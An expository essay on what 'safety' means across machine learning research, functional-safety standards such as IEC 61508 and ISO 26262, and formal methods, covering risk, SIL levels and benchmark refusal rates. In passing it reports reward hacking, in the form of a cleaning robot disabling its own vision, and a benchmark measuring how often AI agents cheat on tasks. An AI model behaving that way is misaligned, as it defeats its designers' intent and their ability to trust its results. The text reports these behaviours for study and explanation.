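# What "safety" means in machine learning papers and in engineering standards

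## Three communities that use the same word

Several fields that now study artificial intelligence use "safety" as a technical term, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Machine learning researchers build programs that learn from examples, and many of them work on keeping those programs from producing harmful output. Functional-safety engineers work on railway signals, brakes, chemical plants and other equipment in which a control system that fails to act can kill someone. Formal-methods researchers prove that a mathematical model of a system does what the system's designers specified.

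In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) retrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to refuse harmful requests, then tested it on seven public collections of such requests. Averaged over the collections, the share of requests that drew a harmful answer fell from 2.87 to 0.91 per cent. Li and colleagues report these figures under the heading "Safety" and write that their method "substantially improves safety". They don't call the model safe, but a reader who sees so few requests succeed could easily do so.

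A functional-safety engineer who saw the same figures could not call the model safe or unsafe without knowing what it was for. Engineers define safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and they judge it for a whole system in its context of use. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2024) reports that the usual answer to what makes AI safe is "it depends", and lists the factors: the other software and hardware, the physical surroundings, the people who act on the output, and even an institution's habit of relying on the tool because it is short of staff. Suppose that a museum uses Qwen3-4B to answer questions about opening hours and a clinic uses it to advise nurses on doses. The 0.91 per cent figure is the same for both, but the model could give a nurse the wrong dose in answer to a legitimate question, and collections of harmful requests do not test for that.

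### Machine learning: trained models, benchmarks and papers

Machine learning researchers mainly make trained models. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights (Qwen3-4B has about four billion). A training procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the model's outputs are close to the desired ones. Nobody writes down the rule by which the model turns a question into an answer, and the rule is hard to work out from the weights afterwards. Habli sees two obstacles to safety work here: the gap between what people want from the model and what they manage to specify, and the difficulty of understanding how the trained model works.

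Researchers therefore judge a model largely by its behaviour on tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Because the items stay the same, separate groups can compare their results. Li and colleagues ran their method and five rival methods on four models, using seven benchmarks for safety and five for general abilities such as mathematics and coding. Other models graded the safety answers. Their method had the lowest average rate of harmful answers on two of the four models, and a rival did better on each of the other two. In this community, success roughly means scoring better than earlier methods on tests that other researchers accept, with little loss of other abilities.

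Researchers announce such results in conference papers of about ten pages. They submit each paper by a deadline, and other researchers review it before the conference accepts or rejects it. The conference paper is usually the main publication in machine learning, whereas in many sciences a conference talk is a preliminary version of a journal article. Most readers of these papers are other researchers who want to know whether the method is worth copying.

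The vocabulary nevertheless reaches a wider public. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the term "safety evaluations" for tests of how a model handles requests that touch on the company's usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index on 1 December in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index scores how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and the firm offers it to people choosing a model.

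Some people in the field think, as an engineer might, that a score of this kind does not describe a model's safety in every setting. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, warned in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) that its tests do not evaluate the safety of models "in general", because the same model may have different safety requirements depending on how, for whom and where someone deploys it.

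### Functional safety: systems, specifications and standards

An engineer regards Qwen3-4B as a component of a system. The system also includes everything that works with the model in use: the program that sends it questions, the machinery or records it can access, and the staff. The textbook chapter *Safety* states that neither software nor a trained model can be unsafe by itself, and that harm becomes possible when the output moves a machine or a person acts on it.

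In a test that the organisation Robocurve published in September 2026, three AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, controlled pairs of real robot arms and were told to carry out five dangerous tasks. Popular AI, in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (2026), counted 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. A machine learning researcher may well read those figures as a case for training models to refuse more. Engineers would first ask who can come within reach of the arms and what stops the motors.

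Their answer would also depend on the setting. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, compare the same humanoid robot in a care home and a factory. In the care home it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so it has to limit its force. In the factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important protection may well be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

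The most basic engineering document is the specification, a statement of what a system must do that is exact enough to check. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, gives an example in its introductory guide to functional safety, IEC (2004). A machine has a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When the operator lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. Both numbers come from an analysis of how the operator could get hurt while cleaning the blade. A requirement such as "Refuse harmful requests" has no measurable threshold like the 5 mm. According to *Safety*, trained models in general have no meaningful functional specification, and people may not even be able to say what a correct output would be.

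A technical standard covers a whole class of products. Electropedia's entry *standard* (2013) defines it roughly as a document of rules or guidelines for common and repeated use, based on consensus and approved by a recognised body. A draft in the joint information technology committee of ISO and IEC, the two big international standards bodies, needs the votes of at least 75 per cent of the national bodies taking part, under the rule in ISO/IEC (1994). IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, was still in its 2010 second edition when Gofore published *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025). Outside assessors such as the TÜV inspection companies often check components against it, which is sometimes called safety certification.

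Designers, suppliers, assessors and regulators read these documents to make a decision. Success means that an assessor or regulator reviews the evidence and approves the product for use, and that nobody gets hurt afterwards.

Engineers do sometimes judge a part on its own. Suppliers sell components that they developed under IEC 61508 for reuse in several industries, and ISO 26262, the standard for electronics in road vehicles, has a category for parts that engineers analyse "out of context". McDermid and colleagues, one of whom advised on such a case, found this kind of analysis harder than it looks. Their example is a flat electric motor for a car. A manufacturer might fit one to each wheel, fit one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or use motors only at the back. The analysts have to consider every arrangement, which takes more work than analysing one actual car. A general-purpose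 language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

### Formal methods: proofs

Formal-methods researchers translate a specification into logic. For a railway signalling system, it might require that no two trains ever have permission to enter the same stretch of track at the same time. The researchers describe the signalling program mathematically and then prove that the requirement holds in every possible run, including runs that no tester would think of trying. They produce proofs, and often software that finds or checks them. Their readers are other researchers and the makers of chips, aircraft controls and similar products, for whom one overlooked case can be ruinous. Because a proof must cover every case, a single harmful answer would defeat anyone trying to prove that a model never gives one, whereas Li and colleagues could reasonably be pleased with 0.91 per cent.

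Some researchers carry this way of working over to trained models. The property they most often try to prove is robustness, which *Safety* writes as

∀x, x′: d(x, x′) < ε ⇒ f(x) = f(x′)

Here f is the model, x an input such as a photograph of a stop sign, d a measure of how much two inputs differ, and ε a small limit. The formula requires that any photograph that differs from the first by less than ε gets the same label. In practice researchers check this around particular inputs, because every classifier has some inputs close to the border between two classes. The formula is exact and can be proved, but a model that mistakes the stop sign for a speed limit sign still satisfies it if it makes the same mistake on every nearby photograph.

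Software engineers have long worried about that gap between what someone proved and what someone needed. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) distinguishes the world, where people write down their needs as requirements, from the machine, where programs have specifications. A proof of correctness shows that a program meets its specification, but someone who understands both sides still has to judge whether the specification matches the requirement. A system can also fail because of a part that the checks didn't cover. Shaw recalls that in July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In Shaw's paraphrase, the company first explained that it had validated its code in February and had released only data overnight.

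### How words travel, and what they can hide

Machine learning systems had begun to cause harm, and safety and security engineers already had methods for finding harm in advance, so machine learning researchers had good reason to borrow them. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) lists some of the borrowed methods, including bug bounties, red teaming (in which testers play the attacker) and failure modes and effects analysis, which traces what follows when a part breaks. The last of these suits hardware that fails at random and at rates an engineer can measure, whereas software fails because of its design. Practitioners know such limits from experience but do not always write them down, and machine learning researchers adopted the names of the methods without the guidance on how to use them. Khlaaf blames the resulting misuse on this unwritten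 knowledge and on the silos between communities.

To an engineer, a "hazard" is a potential source of harm that an analyst looks for in a particular system, such as a blade under a cover. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses benchmarks to "measure hazards from frontier models", and it scores, among other things, how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. That score is useful, but it describes a model's tendency across 25 test scenarios, and an engineer would still have to ask where the cheating could hurt anyone.

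Shaw retells a story from the philosopher Donald Schön in which eight experts looked at malnutrition in Cali, Colombia, and proposed eight solutions. Each expert stated the problem in the terms of a discipline. Nutritionists talked about diets, agronomists about crop yields, and economists about income. Their different vocabularies were a sign that they were working on different problems, and that sign is missing when specialists all use the word "safety".

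Chinese engineers use one word, *anquan*, both for safety (roughly, the system should not harm its surroundings) and for security (hostile surroundings should not harm the system). Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, describes how this could mislead a review meeting. A developer might argue that a self-driving car has a protection against every hazard the team identified, but an attacker who can get a false software update past the signature check could undermine that argument. If the meeting papers call both matters *anquan* problems, Zhao expects that reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete, and never ask for evidence about the signature check. The word "safe" can cause a similar confusion in English, even though English has separate words for safety and security.

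*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues mathematically that once a language model has an external memory and the software to use it, the combination can compute anything a computer can, and no general procedure can decide whether it is safe. This is very bad news for someone who hopes to prove that every run is safe. A functional-safety engineer can accept the theorem and carry on, because engineers do not expect to rule out every accident and ask instead for evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Because they mean different things by "safety", the two could disagree about whether AI safety is "possible" even if they agreed on all the facts.

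Agreeing on definitions would not settle other disputes, such as where protection works. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with few exceptions, asking whether a model is safe is meaningless without specifying a context. For example, the text of a phishing email may be ordinary, with the malicious content on a linked web page that the model never sees, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write emails at all. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, accepts several of their points but replies that the model is sometimes the sensible place to intervene.

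The terms "safety", "guarantee", "assurance" and "alignment" cause most of the confusion. The first three had settled uses in engineering or logic before machine learning researchers adopted them. "Alignment" developed within AI research as a name for getting systems to pursue what people want. Khlaaf objects to this new term because engineers already had one, "requirement", for a statement of what people want from a system.

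## What safety means in engineering standards

Engineers take their definition of safety from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, a short guide for the committees that write other standards. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". ISO/IEC confirmed the 2014 text in July 2025, so it is still current. The terms "risk" and "tolerable" have their own definitions, which depend on further definitions.

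### From harm to safety

Harm means injury to people, damage to their health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is one that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. The blade in the IEC's example is a hazard even while the machine is in a locked storeroom. The hazardous situation begins when an operator lifts the cover to clean the machine.

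Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, how likely a hazardous event is, and what chance people have of avoiding or limiting the harm. A designer can therefore lower the risk from a blade by adding a mechanism that cleans it automatically, which would reduce exposure, or by making it slow down audibly, which would at least give the operator a chance to pull back.

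Tolerable risk is the level of risk "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". This level is a social judgement, so nobody can find it by measuring the blade. According to ISO/IEC, it can also depend on the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, the demands on the product, the product's suitability for its purpose, and cost. They also want the level reviewed when new technology or knowledge makes improvements affordable. A machine can therefore become unsafe even if nobody has altered it. For example, if brakes that stop a blade in a tenth of a second became cheap, a committee might well stop tolerating brakes that take one second.

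Residual risk is the risk that remains after the designers have taken protective measures. Some always remains, so an analyst has to judge whether it is tolerable. The analyst identifies the likely users, the intended use and the foreseeable misuse, then looks for hazards at every stage from installation to disposal. The analyst estimates the risk from each hazard and compares it with the tolerable level. If the risk is too high, the designers reduce it and the analyst repeats the assessment, also checking that the changes have not created another intolerable risk.

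Designers should first try to remove the hazard or reduce the risk through the design itself, then add guards, and only then rely on instructions. Design comes first because guards can fail, people bypass them, and people don't always read manuals.

Foreseeable misuse is use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". This includes the behaviour of all kinds of users, including children, elderly people and people with disabilities. If a supplier knows that operators reach under a machine's cover to free a jam, it has to design for that, even if the manual forbids it.

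According to clause 4 of ISO/IEC Guide 51, the public often misunderstands "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. The guide advises standards writers to avoid "safety" and "safe" as adjectives where they add no information, since readers are likely to take them as a promise of no risk. Writers should name the objective instead, as in "protective helmet" for "safety helmet" or "slip resistant floor-covering" for "safe floor-covering". A machine learning author who followed this advice might replace the heading "Safety" above a table of refused requests with "Refusal of harmful requests".

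The fourth clause is also slightly inconsistent with the formal definition. It describes "safe" as the state of being protected from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm, whereas the definition mentions only risk. If a helmet's plastic turns brittle after two winters and nobody has noticed, the helmet could be safe by that clause but unsafe by the definition. The difference matters most for new technology, where people have had little time to recognise the hazards.

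### The blade and its safety integrity level

A good deal of safety involves no control system. The IEC gives the example of an electric motor that could overheat. A sensor in the windings that switches the motor off in time provides functional safety, because the protection depends on equipment responding correctly to an input. Better insulation could protect people from the same hazard, but it doesn't respond to an input, so it counts as safety but not as functional safety. In the *Safety* entry of its online vocabulary, the IEC cautions that the meaning of "safety" may change "completely" in compounds such as "functional safety" and "safety belt".

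IEC 61508 organizes safety work into a life cycle of sixteen steps, from first concept to decommissioning. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, follows a car through some of them. Early on, analysts list the ways the car could go dangerously wrong, such as a wheel falling off at speed. They turn each into a constraint (the wheel must not come loose, or the driver must get a warning in good time) and assign it to the parts it concerns. The wheel constraint applies to the hubs and axles but not to the sunroof. Later steps set how often someone must check the wheel nuts.

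For the blade, the hazard analysis identifies the safety function, which is to stop the blade within one second once the cover has lifted 5 mm. The risk assessment then determines how dependable that function must be. According to the IEC, if the function fails, the operator could lose a hand or only get a bruise, and the operator might lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month. The worse the injury and the more frequent the exposure, the more dependable the function has to be. The IEC's example requires safety integrity level 2, or SIL 2, on a scale from 1 to 4.

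The level applies to the whole chain that carries out the function: the switch on the cover, the circuit, the contactors that cut the power, the motor and the brake. A manufacturer cannot reach SIL 2 with an excellent switch if the brake is poor. If one electronic system performs several safety functions that are not sufficiently independent, the whole system must meet the requirements of the most demanding function.

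Each level has a numerical target, which takes one of two forms. Some functions wait for rare events, like an airbag, and for these the target is a probability of failure each time the function has to act. Others act often or all the time, and for these it is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. IEC 61508 draws the line at one demand a year. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* reproduces the targets from the 2010 edition:

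| Level | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: average frequency of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | at least 10⁻⁵, below 10⁻⁴ | at least 10⁻⁹, below 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | at least 10⁻⁴, below 10⁻³ | at least 10⁻⁸, below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | at least 10⁻³, below 10⁻² | at least 10⁻⁷, below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | at least 10⁻², below 10⁻¹ | at least 10⁻⁶, below 10⁻⁵ |

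If an operator cleans the blade every day, the right-hand column applies to its interlock. SIL 2 then means less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or roughly one in 114 years of continuous running. The lower limits restrict what anyone may claim and do not require a SIL 4 function to fail occasionally. However good the equipment, the standard does not accept a claim of fewer than one failure in 100,000 demands or in a billion hours.

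For a function that waits for rare events, engineers can work backwards from the tolerable risk. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, a reprint of IEC guidance by a maker of automation equipment, gives the formula

h = d × PFDavg

where h is the rate at which the hazardous event happens, d is the rate at which the safety function has to act, and PFDavg is its average probability of failing when it does. Suppose that a chemical reactor overheats once every two years (d = 0.5 a year) and that the tolerable rate of explosions is one in a thousand years (h = 0.001). The emergency shutdown may then fail on no more than 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002 of the occasions that call for it, or once in 500, which puts it in SIL 2. The formula holds only if the shutdown system is adequately independent of the reactor's ordinary controls. If one power cut can disable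 both, the true rate of explosions will be higher.

### Random and systematic failure

IEC 61508 distinguishes random failures from systematic ones. Random failures occur as hardware wears out. Nobody can predict when a particular relay contact will weld itself shut, for example, but engineers can estimate how often this happens from records of thousands of relays. A systematic failure has a definite cause in how people specified, designed, built or used the system, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. If a programmer types 50 mm where the specification has 5 mm, every machine with that program has the fault from its first day. Fitting a second relay is a good defence against random failures, but a second copy of the program wouldn't protect against the programmer's mistake because it would contain the same error.

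IEC 61508 treats all software failures as systematic. Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity*, another reprint from the IEC, concludes from this that software has no safety integrity level in isolation. "SIL 3 software" is shorthand for software whose developers used techniques suited to a particular SIL 3 safety function. Engineers can generally show by calculation that they have met the targets in the table only for random hardware failures. For software, assessors judge how well the developers specified, designed, implemented and checked the program, and they expect more rigour at higher levels.

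One reason for this arrangement is that measuring a failure rate would take so much testing. If dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a million hours, a tester needs about three million hours without a failure, which is 342 years on one machine or a year on 342 machines. Showing that the rate is below the top of the SIL 4 band would take 300 million hours. When a programmer corrects a fault, the changed program is a new item, so strictly the count starts again.

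*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that software failures can have a probability, contrary to some engineers who conclude that statistics have no place in judging software. A program that fails on a given input will always fail on it, but which inputs it will receive is uncertain. This argument seems right, and it shows a weakness in the IEC's approach. A developer who follows every SIL 3 procedure has demonstrated suitable care, but an assessor still has to trust that such care produces a program that fails in fewer than one in a thousand cases.

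The two parts of a SIL also matter for reading machine learning results. The 0.91 per cent of harmful answers that Li and colleagues reported should not be read as SIL 2, although it falls inside the SIL 2 band for failure on demand. Nobody had derived the refusals from a hazard in a particular system, the seven collections of requests were not a sample of what users in that system would ask, and a benchmark score contains no evidence about how carefully the model was developed.

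### Cars and weapons

Standards for particular industries keep the general idea but change the wording, sometimes in ways that change what counts as harm. The IEC's 2004 guide, unlike Guide 51, counts damage to property or the environment only when it leads to people getting hurt. Ladkin gives the example of an Airbus A340 that overran the runway at Quito in November 2007. Nobody was injured, but the aircraft had to be scrapped. This was an accident under American regulations. It involved no harm as IEC 61508 defines the term, although the damage to the aircraft counts as harm under Guide 51.

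ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of the ISO 26262 series, adapts IEC 61508 to cars, trucks and motorcycles. The series replaces IEC 61508's "not tolerable" with "unreasonable", which describes risk that people judge unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". It defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that malfunctioning electronics cause. Functional safety doesn't cover electric shock or fire unless a malfunction directly causes it.

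The series also has its own grades, from ASIL A (the lowest) to ASIL D (the highest). *Determining Risk in Automotive Applications* explains that analysts estimate probability and severity separately, rather than multiplying them into one number, and combine them with controllability, the chance that the driver or someone else involved can still prevent the harm. Total brake failure gets a much higher grade than a seat heater that won't switch on.

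ISO 26262 assumes that the function would be safe if everything worked as intended. That assumption may not hold for a car that has to interpret its surroundings, so a second standard, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), numbered ISO 21448, covers the "safety of the intended functionality". It defines this as the absence of unreasonable risk from gaps in the specification or limits in performance. A car with no electronic fault can still be dangerous if its sensors misperceive a scene, its software handles unusual weather badly, or its decisions surprise the people around it. ISO notes that these factors are particularly relevant to systems that use machine learning.

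ISO 21448 also covers people's mistakes, such as a driver who stops paying attention while the car steers itself under supervision, or who believes the system is on when it is off. It excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. It also excludes cyberattacks and eye damage from a laser sensor's beam, which are covered by separate standards. A manufacturer's statement that a car complies with ISO 26262 therefore concerns malfunctions, not the car's overall safety. ISO has marked both ISO 21448 and parts of ISO 26262 for revision.

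The American armed forces use MIL-STD-882E, whose main text is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). The current version, with amendments, is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). The standard has the strictest written definition of safety, which is freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. A loaded weapon could not meet this definition if it were read literally. In practice, engineers are expected to eliminate hazards where possible and otherwise to minimise the risk, and somebody then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

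The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as risk that "the appropriate acceptance authority" is willing to accept without further mitigation, and a separate instruction specifies who that authority is. The definition does not mention the values of society. The decision is easier to trace than under Guide 51 because an investigator can find out who made it, but the people exposed to the risk may have had no part in it.

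### Reliable, safe, or both

Reliability means that a system does what its designers specified, for as long as they specified. Engineers distinguish it from safety because a system can have either one without the other. An uncovered blade that starts at every press of a button is perfectly reliable, but it can cut off a finger. ISO 21448 exists because the same problem can take subtler forms. For example, an emergency braking system could have a failure rate of zero and still hit a person pushing a bicycle, because its camera, computer and brakes all met a specification that never mentioned such people.

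Safe but unreliable systems are common. Ladkin mentions a car engine that cuts out on starting, which annoys the driver but is not a dangerous failure. Similarly, if an interlock stops a blade several times a shift for no reason, the manufacturer loses money but nobody gets hurt.

But the interlock may not stay safe for long, because operators who lose half an hour a day to false alarms may tape the switch down. The designer should have considered this, since it is readily predictable behaviour. Reliability can thus contribute to safety by giving operators less reason to disable the interlock, even when each individual failure is harmless.

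Safety depends on the setting as well as the machine, so the same machine can be safe in a factory and unsafe in a kitchen. ISO/IEC point out that an employer can often control risk through training, procedures and compulsory protective equipment, which may all be missing at home. If the machine with the blade were used in a family kitchen, the one-second stop that protects a trained operator might be too slow to protect a child's hand.

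ISO/IEC note that having few or no accidents does not necessarily imply a low risk. For example, a shutdown system that has never had to act has no recorded failures, whether or not it works.

### Objections from engineers

Ladkin, a professor in Bielefeld, objects that the definition doesn't specify who accepts the risk, whether lawmakers, politicians, or the people exposed to it. In 2008, he tested the definition on German roads, where more than 5,000 people a year were dying, about one in 15,000 inhabitants, and Germans kept driving. He argued that if their driving shows that they accept this risk, the roads are safe by definition, and so are every other country's roads, whatever the death toll. Police who campaign against bad driving would then be opposing society's current values.

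The argument works only if continuing an activity means accepting its risk. The rest of Guide 51 gives some reason to deny this, since committees following it are supposed to weigh what is achievable and lower the tolerable level of risk when improvement becomes feasible. A society that pays for speed cameras evidently does not consider its present number of road deaths good enough. The argument is weaker against the phrase "societal moral concepts" in ISO 26262, because how people behave on the road is poor evidence of what their moral ideas permit.

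In England, courts and regulators also supply some of what the definition omits by deciding which risks are acceptable. English law requires employers to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable", a test that goes back to a 1949 judgment about a coal mine. Ladkin reports that the British safety regulator uses IEC 61508 to help decide whether someone has met this test. His complaint still applies in fields with neither a regulator nor an established standard.

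Engineers disagree about what level of risk is acceptable even where standards exist. A preview of Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2025*, a German conference on vehicle safety, points out that if more than 100,000 cars each use a driver-assistance system for over 1,000 hours, the chance of at least one accident somewhere in the fleet is far from zero. Those figures give 100 million hours of use, so even a rate of one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, the edge of SIL 4, would produce about one such failure. The speaker proposes making critical events so improbable that nobody would expect one during the product's lifetime. This is stricter than setting an acceptable number of accidents, but someone still has to choose a numerical limit.

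Ladkin's second complaint is about the order of the concepts. In *Failure Modes in ML*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2019) calls the IEC's definition "too indirect", since risk seems to him to arise out of safety, not the other way round. He would prefer something like "the (analysis and) avoidance of harm". His definition is easier to understand and copes better with deliberate attacks, for which he thinks nobody can measure a probability. But any machine with a blade could cause some harm, so a designer told only to avoid harm cannot tell when the brake is good enough. The notion of tolerable risk, though awkward, is meant to answer that question.

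Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticizes the methods used to achieve safety more than the definition itself. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) she argues that many accidents in complex systems come from interactions between parts that all work as designed. Her examples include the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that its legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, as the engineers expected, and that the software mistook the signal for touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. No component had broken, so an analysis based only on how often each part fails would have missed the danger. Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system, and accidents as failures to control it. ISO 21448 is consistent with part of her argument, and defenders of IEC 61508 can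 reply that it has always listed wrong specifications among the causes of dangerous failure. Her criticism applies most to engineers who treat the SIL calculation as the main part of the job.

The Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel wants to define safety as a condition in which as many things as possible go right. He calls this Safety-II, and he calls the traditional view, in which as few things as possible go wrong, Safety-I. Nurses and pilots constantly adjust their work to conditions that their procedures don't cover, and Hollnagel thinks that investigators who study only accidents never learn how these adjustments succeed. Leveson replied in a 2020 paper, *Safety III*, that his Safety-I misdescribes what safety engineers do. Safety-II is also difficult to apply to rare events, because managers who study ten thousand ordinary days at a chemical plant may learn a great deal about their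 staff but very little about a valve that has to close once in thirty years.

The people in these disputes agree that safety concerns harm to people and things in actual use. Ladkin's message, written in a discussion of machine learning failures, reminded the other engineers on the list that "AI safety" people do not use the IEC's definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. He added that they sometimes seemed to confuse safety with reliability.

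## How the meaning of safety widened in machine learning research

Some machine learning researchers started from the engineers' idea of safety. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, adapted it for programs that learn from data. In the ten years since, other researchers have used the word to mean preventing accidents, human extinction or harmful chatbot answers. The older uses remain, so a reader may find all of them at the same conference.

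### Engineering safety for trained models

Varshney, a researcher at IBM, defined safety as reducing or minimising the risk and uncertainty of harmful events. "Risk" is the expected severity of harm when people know the probabilities, and "uncertainty" applies when they don't. An unwanted outcome counts as harm only if it affects people severely enough, so a film that streams at slightly the wrong quality isn't a safety matter.

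Ordinary machine learning deals with such events rather badly. A training procedure typically looks for the model h with the lowest average error on m examples:

R(h) = (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, such as a patient's test results, yᵢ is the correct answer, and L is the penalty for the difference between that answer and the model's. A low average penalty can hide several problems. The examples may come from a different hospital than the one that will use the model. They may also include nobody with a certain rare combination of symptoms, so the model's answer for such a patient rests on built-in assumptions rather than evidence. A clinic that uses the model on a handful of patients has more reason to worry about the worst error than about the average. L also usually measures only how far the model's answer is from the correct one, without accounting for what the mistake does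 to the patient.

Varshney recommended strategies from engineering for consequential decisions such as diagnoses, loans and prison sentences. An engineer can make an airship inherently safer by filling it with something other than hydrogen. Similarly, a developer can make a system inherently safer by choosing a model people can interpret and leaving out any input that doesn't cause the outcome. A fuse lets a circuit fail safely, and a model can do much the same by passing doubtful cases to a person instead of answering.

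Varshney already counted unfairness as a safety issue. He wrote that in some prediction problems, the risk of harm to people of one race or gender should not exceed other people's risk by more than a set factor, and he treated this limit as a kind of safety factor. He also called the disclosure of personal details in published data a safety issue.

Varshney's definition differs slightly from the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51 because his threshold applies to the severity of an outcome, whereas the guide's limit applies to the risk. If a machine's handle gave every operator a mild rash, an engineer might well find the risk intolerable, but the rash might not count as harm under Varshney's definition. A developer also can't use his definition to determine when the risk is low enough.

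### Accidents

Five months later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) started instead from the designer's intentions. It describes an accident as a case where the designer had a task in mind but the system produced "harmful and unexpected results". Its running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

The designer may give the robot the wrong objective. It might then knock over a vase to reach a mess faster (a negative side effect), or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). The right objective may also be impractical to check often. The robot should keep a stray phone and throw away a sweet wrapper, but it can't ask the staff about every object (scalable oversight). Other accidents come from learning. The robot might put a wet mop into an electrical socket while trying out ways to mop (unsafe exploration), or use habits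 it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that researchers could begin to experiment on. They set no minimum severity for an accident, so a robot knocking over a vase counts, and they set no tolerable level of risk. They left out superintelligent machines because they thought such extreme scenarios could make discussion "unnecessarily speculative". They supported work on privacy, fairness and security but treated accidents as a separate problem. Near the end of the paper, they listed those three topics and deliberate misuse under the heading "Related Problems in Safety".

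Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the five problems with real failures. Their example for safe exploration was a woman in Arizona who was hit and killed by one of Uber's self-driving test cars in March 2018. The software had failed to identify her, and the driver who was supposed to take over was looking at a phone. Managers could check drivers' behaviour afterwards but rarely did, and the American accident investigators criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture".

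"Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited" illustrates side effects with a contest Netflix held to improve its film recommendations. Subscribers sued because the contest exposed their private records. The harm was a loss of privacy rather than a robot's accident, and Netflix stood to gain from the use of the data. The paper's example for oversight is a tool for cancer doctors that IBM built with a Houston hospital. The hospital spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law kept patients' records out of reach, so the tool relied on guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general, and no physician trusted it enough to use it on actual patients.

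Raji and Dobbe conclude that the 2016 list focuses on what a developer controls, such as the objective and training, and neglects engineering mistakes, institutions and the people affected. Three hand-picked cases can't show how often the list fails. The Uber crash also fits poorly under unsafe exploration, which in the original paper means a learning system trying a dangerous action for itself. But an engineer investigating the crash would have looked at the managers early on, and none of the list's five headings covers them.

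### Extinction and harmful answers

Worry about extinction predates both 2016 papers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about what a machine far more intelligent than people might do to humanity. They say *Concrete Problems* turned these philosophical concerns into a technical programme. Amodei and colleagues described a looser connection, listing a "futurist community" among several groups whose work was broadly related to their own.

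*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gave the concern a separate name, "existential safety", and explicitly set aside other safety problems. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) omits the qualifier "existential" and describes AI safety as a field that "focuses on long-term risks" from artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It cites *Concrete Problems* as the field's landmark paper. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the accident categories from *Concrete Problems*, which that paper illustrated with a cleaning robot, to analyse how AI might wipe out humanity.

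With chatbots, "safety" came to cover much smaller harms. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, applies the word to "undesirable model or system behaviors that can cause user or organizational harm". Its examples are harmful content, bias and hallucination, in which a model states something false as if it were true. This usage is older than the framework, since the MLCommons benchmark of 2024 already tested chatbots for harmful answers. Including "organizational harm" makes the meaning very different from the one in engineering, because a chatbot that insults a customer could damage a company's reputation without injuring anyone.

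| Source | Harm | System | When is it safe enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide 51 | Injury, or damage to health, property or the environment | The whole system in its context of use | When the risk is tolerable on society's current values |
| Varshney | Outcomes whose human cost passes a threshold | A model together with the people and institutions that use it | No fixed point; reduce risk and uncertainty |
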